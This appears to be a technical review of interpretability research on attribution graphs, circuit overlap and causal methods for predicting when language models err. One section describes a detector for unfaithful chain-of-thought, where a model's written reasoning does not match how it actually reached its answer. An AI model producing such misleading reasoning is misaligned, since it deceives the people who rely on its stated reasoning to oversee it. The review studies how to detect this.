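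4. Compute the edge from each node s to each later node t as A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t), where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the total weight of the linear paths from s to t. Because everything else is frozen, the input to a feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.
5. Prune the graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, down to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behavior that the graph explains.

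### What the graph leaves out

Transcoder errors enter the graph as nodes with no incoming edges. If the transcoder has no feature for an intermediate step, the graph shows the step's effect but not its causes, so two prompts that reach the step by different routes look the same there. Pruning can make similar computations look different, because a node may fall just above the cutoff on one prompt and just below it on another.

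Freezing attention leaves a larger gap, because the graph then shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly through the attention patterns. Franco and colleagues found that the signals guiding attention in GPT-2 Small differed between name orders. A graph with frozen attention would omit this difference and could produce a false match.

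Ameisen and colleagues also warn that identical outputs on a prompt don't guarantee identical mechanisms, so they change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself in the last digit and kept the tens. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same logic would give 92. Across prompts, the effects were generally of the kind the graphs predicted, with some deviations. The experiments also held attention patterns fixed, so they don't test what the graphs leave out about attention.

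### Four ways to compare two graphs

Suppose a model answers "Austin" to both "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and a reworded version of it. The attribution graphs for the two prompts have the same five nodes: the token "Dallas", a feature for Texas, a feature for capitals, a feature that promotes saying "Austin", and the output "Austin". The weights in this example are invented.

| Edge | Two-step graph | Shortcut graph |
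|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 5 | 5 |
| Texas → say Austin | 4 | 0 |
| Dallas → say Austin | 0 | 4 |
| capital → say Austin | 2 | 2 |
| Texas → Austin | 0 | 1 |
| say Austin → Austin | 6 | 6 |

In the two-step graph, the model goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In the shortcut graph, Dallas promotes Austin directly, and the Texas feature is active but contributes little. Removing that feature would lower the total reaching the output from 6 to 2 in the two-step graph, but only from 7 to 6 in the shortcut graph.

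Now add a third prompt, about Oakland, whose graph has the same weights as the two-step graph but with Oakland, California and Sacramento in place of Dallas, Texas and Austin. Four kinds of comparison give these results:

| Comparison | Two-step and shortcut | Two-step and Oakland |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap of nodes | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Weighted overlap of edges | 0.59 | 0 |
| Weighted overlap of edges after matching nodes by role | 0.59 | 1.00 |
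| Longest path, as a statistic of shape | 3 edges against 2 | 3 edges in both |

If the mechanism is the route from city to capital, the Oakland graph should match the two-step graph and the shortcut graph should not. Comparing the graphs by shared nodes gets both cases wrong. Comparing them by shared edges correctly distinguishes the shortcut from the two-step graph, but wrongly treats Oakland as different too. Matching nodes by role gets both cases right, but someone must first decide that Texas and California play the same role. Statistics of graph shape don't require matching nodes, but they ignore what the nodes represent, so an unrelated task whose graph has the same shape would also match.

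Ameisen and colleagues grouped nodes by hand. On the acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and the researchers merged them because only the initial D mattered. They tried automatic clustering, but no method covered every grouping they needed. Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a result from Anthropic's companion paper, in which the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. How similar such circuits appear depends partly on which nodes the researchers merge.

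### Concept graphs over a hundred prompts

An attribution graph usually traces which features contributed to the logit of the next token. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, instead trace which features raised a prompt's score on a probe for a concept, since a model may recognize a toxic quotation without writing anything toxic itself. The probe's direction is the average activation on examples of the concept minus the average on counterexamples. They built these graphs for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly in Gemma 2 2B.

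An attribution graph depends heavily on the target it explains. For toxicity, the probe graph and the next-token graph for the same prompt shared about 166 nodes, while about 190 appeared only in the probe graph and 347 only in the next-token graph, a Jaccard overlap of 0.24. Removing the probe-only nodes cut the toxicity score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing the nodes found only in the next-token graph changed the next token every time and left the toxicity score at 102. Graphs from two prompts are therefore comparable only if they explain the same kind of target.

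To measure consistency, Palit and colleagues took 100 prompts per concept and fitted a model that predicts each prompt's probe score from the features in its attribution graph. The most predictive features appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, while much of the rest varied from prompt to prompt. They conclude that many different circuits share a stable core.

This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because choosing the most predictive features also tends to choose common ones. A feature present in only one or two of 100 prompts can't explain much of the variation in scores. A feature can also have a high ratio and still be absent from most graphs. If a random feature appeared in 3 percent of them, one six times as common would appear in 18 percent. The two main toxicity features, which respond to insults about intelligence and to expletives, were each present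 in about half of the prompts.

A recurring feature may also have little to do with the concept. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 graphs, but it was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it probably responds to the kind of text. The comparison is based only on which features are present, so the two-step and shortcut graphs would count as identical.

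As one would hope, the average Jaccard overlap between the graphs for truthfulness and reasoning was low, at most 0.07 whichever layers the researchers compared. But Palit and colleagues saw overlap in the same low range within a single concept, so one could not conclude from an overlap of 0.07 between two prompts that they involved different concepts.

The study also tested whether the shape of the graphs predicts probe accuracy. For every concept and layer, it averaged 35 statistics over the 100 graphs, such as edge density and how far influence is concentrated in a few nodes, and used them to predict the accuracy of the probe at that layer. The predicted and actual accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a prediction from layer depth alone. On the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation was 0.81, but it fell to 0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero,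 once the researchers removed the differences in average accuracy between concepts. On that model, predictions for a concept left out of the fitting had correlations from −0.74 to 0.48. Since the method averages over prompts, it can't be used to judge a single input.

### Groups of nodes that carry over between prompts

Automatic grouping could make matching by role practical. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups the neurons in a set of graphs by what they do. For each neuron and prompt, it computes how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. The similarity of two neurons on a prompt is the harmonic mean of two cosines, one between their input contributions and one between their output contributions, with negative cosines set to zero. The score is high only if both cosines are high. Cosines of 0.9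 and 0.3 give 0.45, and cosines of 0.9 and −0.5 give 0, so neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the output tend to end up in different groups.

The method averages the similarity score for two neurons over the prompts where both are in the graph, and sets it to zero if no such prompts exist. This is a drawback for comparing prompts, because two features that feature splitting has separated by context may never occur together, even if they do the same job. Their similarity is then zero, and the method can join them only through other nodes that resemble both.

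A language model then writes a description of each group. Arora and colleagues check it by having a model predict, from the description alone, which tokens drive the group and which outputs it promotes. On questions about state capitals, these predictions correlated with the true values at 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs. Predictions from descriptions written by people reached 0.78 and 0.65. These scores measure how well a description fits the prompts used, not whether the group does the same job on other prompts.

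Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, test that more directly. They run each feature in a graph on a few extra prompts about the same concepts, then use fixed rules to give it a role and a name. One feature in the Dallas graph was active on "is" and looked like a detector for that word. On the extra prompts, it was active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the rules labeled it as promoting the word "capital". For the Dallas prompt, the rules sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight named groups.

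They then suppressed the groups for one state and amplified the corresponding groups from another state's graph. The model's answer switched to the other state's capital in 72.8 percent of 2,450 pairs. Intervening on random features of the same number and depth switched the answer in 0.7 percent of pairs, and intervening on the most influential features, matched for total influence, did so in 4.2 percent. In three other domains, the method succeeded in 78 percent of swaps for characters and authors, 42 percent for products and founders, and 19 percent for paintings and painters, compared with at most 8 percent for random features.

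A successful swap shows that a group of features found on one prompt can do the corresponding job on another, which overlap between graphs does not show. But the test was generous. Birardi and Paulo counted a swap as successful if any of seven combinations of groups worked, searched for a suitable strength when the default failed, and used an amplification factor of 20 by default. The baselines had a similar search, so the comparison between methods is fair, but features amplified this much may have effects they don't normally have.

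### Predicting wrong steps from the shape of the graph

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the shape of an attribution graph shows that a model has made a mistake. Llama 3.1 8B wrote step-by-step solutions to logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. A program marked each step right or wrong on the two artificial tasks. On GSM8K, a stronger language model marked the steps and people reviewed many of its labels.

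For every step, the researchers built a graph and reduced it to a fixed list of statistics. These covered the graph's size, its pattern of connections, the activations and influence of its features, and the certainty of the output. They trained a classifier on these statistics to distinguish wrong steps from correct ones. The ten baselines used output probabilities or activations.

| Tested on | Best baseline | Trained on same task | Trained on one other task | Trained on all three |
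|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.46 (GSM8K), 0.62 (arithmetic) | 0.65 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.55 (GSM8K), 0.70 (logic) | 0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 (logic), 0.57 (arithmetic) | 0.71 |

These AUROCs show that the graphs contain information about errors that the baselines miss, at least within a task. The classifier transfers poorly between tasks. When trained on one task and tested on another, it beat the best baseline in just one case, training on arithmetic and testing on logic, with an AUROC of only 0.62. Training on all three tasks recovered most of the loss, but that requires labeled mistakes from the target task. Even within a task, catching 95 percent of the wrong steps would mean flagging 37 percent of the correct ones on arithmetic and 80 percent on GSM8K.

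The statistics on the pattern of connections, which describe how the model routed information, were the least useful to the classifier. On arithmetic, dropping them lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.91, while dropping the statistics on the features' strength and influence lowered it to 0.88.

Zhao and colleagues also plotted the statistics in two dimensions and found that the wrong steps formed a dense group inside the spread of the correct ones. If the same is true of the full set of statistics, many wrong steps would not stand out by their distance from trusted graphs, and detecting them would require a classifier trained on mistakes.

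Zhao and colleagues traced one error to a feature associated with multiplication. Asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph showed that the multiplication feature was very active. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected a second error by strengthening a weak feature. Both examples were hand-picked, and Zhao and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and think the method requires too much computation for routine checking.

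### Comparing the graph with the stated reasoning

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, use the graphs to ask whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Their method selects a few informative tokens per sentence, traces a small attribution graph for each sentence, and turns each graph into a vector. It represents the written sentence by the model's average activation over its tokens at layer 15. This gives two sentence-by-sentence graphs, one internal and one for the written text, and the score is a distance between them:

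min over π of Σ [α(A₁(i, j) − A₂(k, l))² + (1 − α)‖X₁(i) − X₂(k)‖²] π(i, k) π(j, l).

A holds the edge weights, X holds the node vectors, and π gives how much of each node in one graph corresponds to each node in the other. α sets the relative weight of the connection and node terms. In the Dallas example, if each node is matched to its namesake, the node term is zero and the connection term is (4² + 4² + 1²)/25 = 1.32. The distance could therefore detect when identical nodes are connected differently, which node overlap can't.

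The test data were reasoning texts that people had labeled faithful or unfaithful. Accuracy was 69 percent on logic questions, 78 percent on questions about common misconceptions, 77 percent on algebra and 78 percent on biomedical questions. A language model that judged only the text scored 53, 61, 74 and 70 percent, in the same order. The method of Zhao and colleagues scored 68 percent on misconceptions and 63 percent on algebra, and ran out of memory on the other two.

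The detector has two weaknesses as a test of mechanism. The annotators labeled the texts by observable signs, such as steps that seem to justify an answer chosen in advance, so the detector learned to match the judgments of people who couldn't see the computation. Shen and colleagues also trained it to make the distance small for texts labeled faithful and large for those labeled unfaithful, so a large distance doesn't independently show that the text and the computation disagree.

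The detector transferred well between some subjects and poorly between others. A detector trained on biomedical questions did as well on logic questions as one trained on logic, measured by F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. In most transfers to or from algebra, the F1 score fell by more than half.

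## Circuit overlap as a predictor of arithmetic in words

Zhao and colleagues' classifier could detect wrong steps only after training on labeled mistakes. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses a test closer to the original proposal. It locates the parts that a language model uses for sums written in digits, which most models get right, and then tests whether the model's use of the same parts predicts correct answers to sums written in words.

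The experiment used 2,000 problems, each adding or subtracting two or three numbers of two or three digits. Each problem appeared in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"). Thirteen models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, attempted all of them after seeing one solved example in the same format. Median accuracy was 87.4 percent in digits, 36.4 percent in English, 17.9 percent in Spanish and 6.8 percent in Italian. Every model did best on digits, and no model did better in Spanish than in English, or better in Italian than in Spanish.

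Larger models have a similar weakness. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, wrote 336 arithmetic expressions in the digits of 20 other scripts, such as Devanagari. The accuracy of four large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell by 66 to 87 percent on average, although the models could usually convert the numerals to ordinary digits when asked. Listing the matching digits in the prompt restored much of the lost accuracy.

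### Attribution from the model's own answers

For each problem x, de Varda and colleagues made a sign-flipped version x′, in which every plus becomes a minus and every minus a plus. The model answers both. Suppose it gives 64 for "forty-four plus twenty-two" and 20 for "forty-four minus twenty-two". Both answers are wrong, but the method needs only these two answers, ŷ and ŷ′, and not the correct ones. It measures how strongly the model prefers the first to the second on an input z:

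m(z) = log P(ŷ | z) − log P(ŷ′ | z).

It then rescales this preference so that it equals 0 on x′ and 1 on x:

M(z) = (m(z) − m(x′)) / (m(x) − m(x′)).

Attribution patching then scores each MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt. The score is the difference between the neuron's activations on x and x′, multiplied by the slope of M at x′. A neuron whose activation depends only on the number 44 has the same activation on both prompts, so it scores zero.

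Attribution usually starts from the correct answer. In Italian, where the median model gets 93 percent of the sums wrong, that would find the units that could have produced the correct answer instead of the ones that produced the model's actual answer. The influence score of Lyons Keenan and colleagues uses the model's own answer for much the same reason.

### Overlap and loading

The digit circuit is the 1 percent of units with the highest average scores on the digit problems. De Varda and colleagues compared the other formats with it in two ways.

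The same procedure selects the top 1 percent for another format, such as English, and overlap is the Jaccard index between that set and the digit circuit. Each model therefore has one overlap value for each whole format.

A problem's loading is the sum of its attribution scores over the units of the digit circuit. Since M runs from 0 to 1, a loading of 0.3 means that copying the digit circuit's activations from x into the run on x′ would move the model an estimated three tenths of the way from its answer to x′ toward its answer to x.

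Loading therefore has the form a tester needs, because it scores one new input against a reference set. However, it requires a counterpart prompt, which is easy to write for a sum but not for most requests to a language model. It is also undefined when the model gives the same answer to both versions. De Varda and colleagues excluded such problems, although in most of them the model must have answered at least one version wrongly.

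### Formats and models

| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with digit circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy, across models | Correlation of loading with correctness, across items (median model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 0.29 |

The overlaps are much larger than chance would give. Two random sets that each contain 1 percent of the units have, on average, 0.01 percent of all units in common and cover 1.99 percent together, so their overlap is about 0.005. When two sets of equal size have overlap J, the fraction of each set that is shared is 2J/(1 + J), so an overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the units in the English circuit also belong to the digit circuit. The share is about a seventh for Spanish and about an eighth for Italian.

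Random units are an easy baseline to beat, because the model may need some units for almost any task, as Li and Subramani found for whole components. De Varda and colleagues don't report the overlap between arithmetic and an unrelated task. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) make that kind of comparison in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, using edges instead of neurons. In five models, the circuits for short calculations in digits and in number words overlapped relatively strongly, and both had little in common with the circuits for grammar tasks. The circuit for spelling out an expression in words, without calculating, was not notably similar to the one for calculating from the same digits. So at least some of the overlap seems to come from the arithmetic and not from the form of the prompt.

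In each of the 13 models, the three formats rank in the same order by overlap as by accuracy. But three formats are few, and another factor could explain the match. The models were probably trained on more English text than Spanish or Italian, which could raise both accuracy and overlap in English.

The correlations across models are also uncertain. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.92, and a correlation of 0.58 has an interval of about 0.04 to 0.86. Even these intervals assume the models are independent, but four of the 13 are Qwen models and three are Llama models. The Italian result has a p-value of 0.10. It may be weaker partly because most models get so few Italian sums right that accuracy varies little between them.

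Accuracy and overlap also do not always go together. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examines subject-verb agreement, with a check on 16 languages. Languages with higher accuracy did not necessarily have circuits more similar to those of other languages, and languages with similar accuracy could differ noticeably in overlap.

### Single sums

The test on single problems is the most relevant for a tester. In every model and format with at least 30 correct answers, correctly solved problems had a higher average loading than the others. The correlation between loading and correctness was positive and significant for 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. In English, these correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.56.

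The median correlation for English, 0.38, is moderate. At 36 percent accuracy, it would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.73 if loadings were normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers.

De Varda and colleagues checked these estimates by copying the digit circuit's activations at the last token from the run on x into the run on x′ and measuring what fraction of the preference this restored. The fraction was generally higher on problems that the model solved. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and significant in 32. It was much smaller when they overwrote the same number of random units in each layer.

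### Probes and answer entropy

De Varda and colleagues compared loading with four other predictors on Llama 3.1 8B. Two were probes trained on 2,000 separate digit problems to predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. The other two were measures of confidence, the average log-probability of the model's own answer and the entropy of its next-token probabilities just before it answers. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability.

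They fitted one linear model with all five predictors and divided the explained variance among them, averaging each predictor's contribution over every order of adding them to the model. For example, one predictor might explain 10 percent of the variance alone, another 20 percent, and the two together 24 percent. The weaker predictor contributes 10 points if added first and 4 if added second, so its share is the average, 7 points. The other's share is 17 points.

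Loading explained 11.0 percent of the variance in correctness in English, 5.3 percent in Spanish and 6.0 percent in Italian. Entropy explained 11.9, 20.4 and 11.1 percent. Loading remained a significant predictor in all three formats with the other four predictors included, so it contains some information that entropy lacks. But if only one of these measures can be used, entropy is the better choice. It also needs no correct answers and takes a single run of the model. Similarly, plain confidence was hard to beat at finding errors in image classifiers.

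Loading matched or exceeded both probes in every format. The probes had done well on digits, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.92 in cross-validation, so the change of format probably hurt them. Probes can transfer across some formats, however. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on three-digit addition that predicted with over 90 percent accuracy whether the model was right, and the probes also worked well on the written steps of addition-only word problems. De Varda and colleagues compared loading with probes on only one model, so how the two compare in general remains open.

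### Predicting failure and predicting success

Loading on the digit circuit predicts failure on sums in words better than it predicts success. Accuracy was near zero where loading was low. Accuracy rose with loading, but so did uncertainty about the outcome, because models still answered many high-loading problems incorrectly. A model that engages its digit circuit may still fail for other reasons.

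Low loading gives a tester a reason to distrust an answer, but high loading is only weak evidence that the answer is correct. The opposite pattern would better support the proposal to trust test results wherever the internals match.

Part of the asymmetry may come from how hard the problems were. In Italian, the median model got 93 percent of the sums wrong, so always predicting failure would be right that often without looking inside the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, de Varda and colleagues also used samples in which 80 percent of the answers were correct, and loading still correlated with correctness at 0.30 to 0.38. They report only the correlations for these samples, so it is unclear whether a low loading would still mean almost certain failure for a model that usually succeeds.

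A circuit can be engaged and still give a wrong answer if it receives the wrong values, for example because the model misread a number. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found evidence of this in three Llama models. The researchers gave the models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems, and identified the neurons that mattered in all three formats. When a model solved a calculation as code or as a word problem but got it wrong in symbols, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama 3 8B, this corrected over 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

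Naganna and colleagues conclude that most such failures come from different activation values in a shared circuit, not from a different circuit. But the copied activations come from a run that had already found the right answer, and some of the shared neurons are in late layers, where a probe can read that answer. So the copying may have just transferred the finished result.

### The need for a format the model has mastered

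The method depends on a reference format in which the model is usually right. De Varda and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by building one digit circuit from 1,600 problems the model solved and another from 400 it got wrong. Loading on the first circuit correlated with correctness at 0.38 in English, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.38 in Italian, compared with −0.05, 0.11 and 0.10 for the second. The second circuit was built from fewer problems, so some of the difference could be noise.

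Digits had no special role when 80 percent of the sampled answers in each format were correct. A circuit from any of the four formats then predicted correctness in the other three, with correlations of at least 0.26. But drawing such a sample in Italian requires knowing which answers are correct, which removes the method's main advantage over a trained probe.

De Varda and colleagues suggest that testers usually know in advance which format the model handles well. They propose extending the method to programming languages, with Python as the reference for rarer languages. But the obvious reference can be the wrong one. In tests by Naganna and colleagues, Llama 3 8B got 75.4 percent of multiplications right in symbols and 96.9 percent in Python.

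De Varda and colleagues also admit that they have no theory of why overlap and accuracy correlate, or of when the relationship should stop holding. They measured which units the model engages, not what procedure those units carry out. A tester therefore can't tell in advance whether loading would work for multiplication, let alone for tasks other than arithmetic.

### Circuit stability within one format

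In an earlier study, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Alan Sun (2025) linked circuits to accuracy across different kinds of problem in the same format. Sun assumed that a model with a general method should use it throughout a task. A model that uses a different method for each length of input will eventually be given a length for which it has no method.

Sun avoids choosing a cutoff for the circuit. The soft circuit of a subtask gives every edge e in the network a number,

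c(e) = average of [loss with e ablated − normal loss],

estimated by attribution patching. The similarity K of two soft circuits is the rank correlation of these numbers. Suppose four edges have importances 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on one subtask and 0.8, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on another. Their ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 2, 3, which gives a correlation of 0.4. Two soft circuits are α-equivalent if K is at least α. A model is ε-circuit stable on a task if, for each way of dividing the task into subtasks under consideration, the average K between randomly drawn subtasks exceeds ε.

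The main experiment used Gemma 2 2B on additions of two numbers with one to eight digits each, which makes 64 subtasks. With α at 0.6, these fell into roughly five families:

- both numbers have the same length
- the lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

A model that had fully learned addition would treat 12345 + 67 and 67 + 12345 alike. Gemma's circuits differed between the two orders, and the model did better when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percent.

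The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one, and 80 percent of the families appear between 0.58 and 0.79. Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly as the number of digits increased, and Sun fitted exponential curves to two families with an R² above 0.99. The close fit is weak evidence because each curve had three free parameters and was fitted to at most eight subtasks.

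A second experiment shows that a model can use different circuits and still be about as accurate. Sun gave the small model phi-1.5 true-or-false expressions with and without parentheses. In expressions that contain only "not", parentheses never change the answer, yet the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and adding them lowered its accuracy by 40 percent. In expressions with both "not" and "and", parentheses can change the answer. The circuits also differed, but accuracy stayed about the same. Sun's explanation is that a model should use different circuits when the order of evaluation matters. A tester can therefore treat low similarity as a warning only if they already know which inputs the model should handle the same way.

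In a third experiment, Sun divided a set of questions about sports into five random parts. Asking two larger models to reason step by step made their circuits more similar across the parts and raised their accuracy. Sun calls this preliminary evidence. Random parts of one dataset don't differ systematically, so the similarity mostly reflects how much the circuits vary from sample to sample.

Sun's measure applies to groups of problems, so unlike loading, it can't score a single problem. Sun acknowledges that two different soft circuits may implement the same procedure, but defends counting them as different, arguing that a model with fewer duplicate mechanisms should generalize better. The study didn't test whether the circuit for one family of additions could replace the circuit for another, as the circuits for rare and common words could replace each other in the experiments by Bayat Makou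 and colleagues.

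## Causal tests of whether a known mechanism is at work on a new input

Loading doesn't show what the units in a circuit compute. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, test the computation more directly. They take a task that a language model usually gets right, write down the steps that lead to a correct answer, and find where the model stores the result of an intermediate step. They then run the model on a new input, copy the value it stores for that step into its runs on tested inputs, and check whether the answers change as the steps predict. If they do, the model is probably using its usual mechanism on the new input, and its answer to that input is more likely to be correct.

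### Locating a step inside the model

The steps form a high-level causal model, a small program whose variables should each correspond to something inside the network. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, gives the general theory of when such a program faithfully simplifies a network.

In the name-completion task, the network must complete a text such as "Ann and Tom were working at the school. Tom decided to give a book to" with the name that occurs only once. The program has one intermediate variable, position, which records whether that name comes first or second in the opening. Here position is "first", so the answer is Ann.

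An interchange intervention tests whether a particular place in the network holds this variable. Suppose the model also answers a prompt about Kate and Paul in which Kate gives the book, so position is "second" and the answer is "Paul". The researchers copy the activation at the chosen place from the Kate run into the Ann run. If the place holds position, the model should now answer "Tom", the second name in the Ann prompt. If it answers "Paul", that suggests the place holds the name. If it still answers "Ann", the copied activation probably doesn't carry the choice.

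An activation holds much more than one variable, and copying all of it replaces the rest too. (The swaps between rare and common words in Pythia replaced the entire running vector.) Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a few directions in the activation that carry the variable and swaps only those:

r_new = r_base − QᵀQ r_base + QᵀQ r_source.

Here r_base is the activation in the run that receives the value, r_source is the activation in the run that supplies it, and the rows of Q are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. For example, let r_base be (3, 1), r_source be (1, 5) and the only direction be (0.6, 0.8). Their components along that direction are 2.6 and 4.6, so the base activation moves 2 units along it, to (4.2, 2.6). Its component at right angles to the direction stays at 1.8.

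The researchers found Q by adjusting the directions until the swapped runs gave the answers that the program predicts, training on 10,000 pairs from 1,024 prompts that the model had answered correctly. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the swapped run gives the predicted answer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the position variable worked best in layers 9 to 12, on the last token of the repeated name's second mention.

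### A prompt with Chinese names

In one of the shifted settings, Huang and colleagues replaced common American names with names of ancient Chinese poets, written in Chinese characters, and the model's accuracy fell from 98 to 83 percent. For example, a prompt might say that Li Qingzhao and Ouyang Xiu are working together and Li Qingzhao decides to give the book. The right answer is Ouyang Xiu, the second name, so position should be "second". Counterfactual simulation takes four steps.

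1. Run the model on this prompt and record the part of the activation that holds position.
2. Draw k tested prompts that the model answered correctly, such as the one about Ann and Tom.
3. Run each of them again with the recorded value in place of its own.
4. Check whether each run now gives the second name in its own text, so "Tom" for the example prompt.

The score of the new input x is the share of runs that do:

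score(x) = (1/k) Σ 1[a_i = h(i, v)].

Here a_i is the answer of run i after the swap, v is the expected value of position, and h(i, v) is the answer the program predicts for tested prompt i when position has the value v. If three of four runs switch to the predicted name, the score is 0.75. Using several tested prompts averages out the influence of everything other than position in their activations. Another version of the score uses the probabilities the swapped runs give to the first few tokens of the expected output, so the answer doesn't have to be extracted from the text.

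A tester can get the expected value v from either the new prompt or the model's answer to it. To get v from the prompt, the tester must apply the rule for the right answer, and a tester who can do that can simply check the model's answer. Getting v from the model's answer avoids this problem, and the score then measures whether the answer agrees with the position that the model computed. The basic method does this for programs with a single intermediate variable.

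Value probing takes less computation because it needs no swaps once the variable's location is known. A linear classifier is trained on tested prompts to read the variable's value from the located directions, and the score is the highest probability it gives to any value. For example, the score is 0.97 if the classifier gives "second" a probability of 0.97, and 0.55 if it gives the two positions 0.55 and 0.45. A low score can indicate that the model doesn't represent the value clearly. But the score is still high if the model confidently computes the wrong position.

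### Five tasks and ten shifts

The researchers tested these methods on name completion and four other tasks. In PriceTag, the model judges whether an item's price lies between two amounts. In RAVEL, it names the country of a city. In MMLU, it answers multiple-choice exam questions. In UnlearnHP, it is told to pretend it doesn't know the Harry Potter books and must not say which book a passage comes from.

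Each task has two shifted settings, which change the wording or input values but not the method for solving the task. Accuracy fell by 1 to 27 points. Every test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The baselines were the probability of the model's own answer (its confidence) and probes trained on labeled right and wrong answers.

The table gives AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones in seven of the ten settings. For each setting, the confidence column gives the best of four variants, and the last column gives the better of the two versions of counterfactual simulation.

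| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at last token of prompt | Probe on located variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Name completion, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, Japanese template | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, example cities from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
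| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings, and Huang and colleagues report a 13.84 percent gain in average AUROC over prior baselines. The gain depends on the baseline. In the seven settings above, simulation averages 0.88, compared with 0.73 for the simplest confidence score. Choosing the best baseline for each setting in hindsight would give an average of 0.80.

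Confidence did as well as simulation, or nearly as well, in several settings, and it was clearly better on longer Harry Potter passages. Simulation led by only about 0.03 with the Japanese template and with the reworded Harry Potter prompt, and its results on the reworded prompt varied by 0.06 between random splits of the data. On ordinary MMLU questions, confidence had an AUROC of 0.810 and simulation 0.785.

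RAVEL shows most clearly when the extra work is useful. The prompt gives two example cities and the country they are in, and the researchers varied that country.

| Country of the example cities | Model's accuracy | Confidence (best variant) | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
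| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

When the model was almost as accurate as usual, the confidence and simulation scores were equally good. As its accuracy fell, which is when a tester most needs a warning, confidence became much less informative but simulation did not.

Some of simulation's advantage comes from knowing how to extract the answer from the text. In PriceTag with another currency, simulation scored 0.856 when a hand-written rule extracted the yes or no, but only 0.624, slightly below confidence, when it used token probabilities. Similarly, on RAVEL with the larger Llama-2-13b-chat, it scored 0.877 with extraction and 0.608 without.

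### Strong causes that predict nothing

Huang and colleagues found that AUROC, their measure of how well a variable predicts correctness, generally rose with interchange intervention accuracy, their measure of its causal effect. The relationship disappeared as that accuracy approached 1. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but were poor predictors of whether the answer was right. The researchers think this is because the model computes these variables easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

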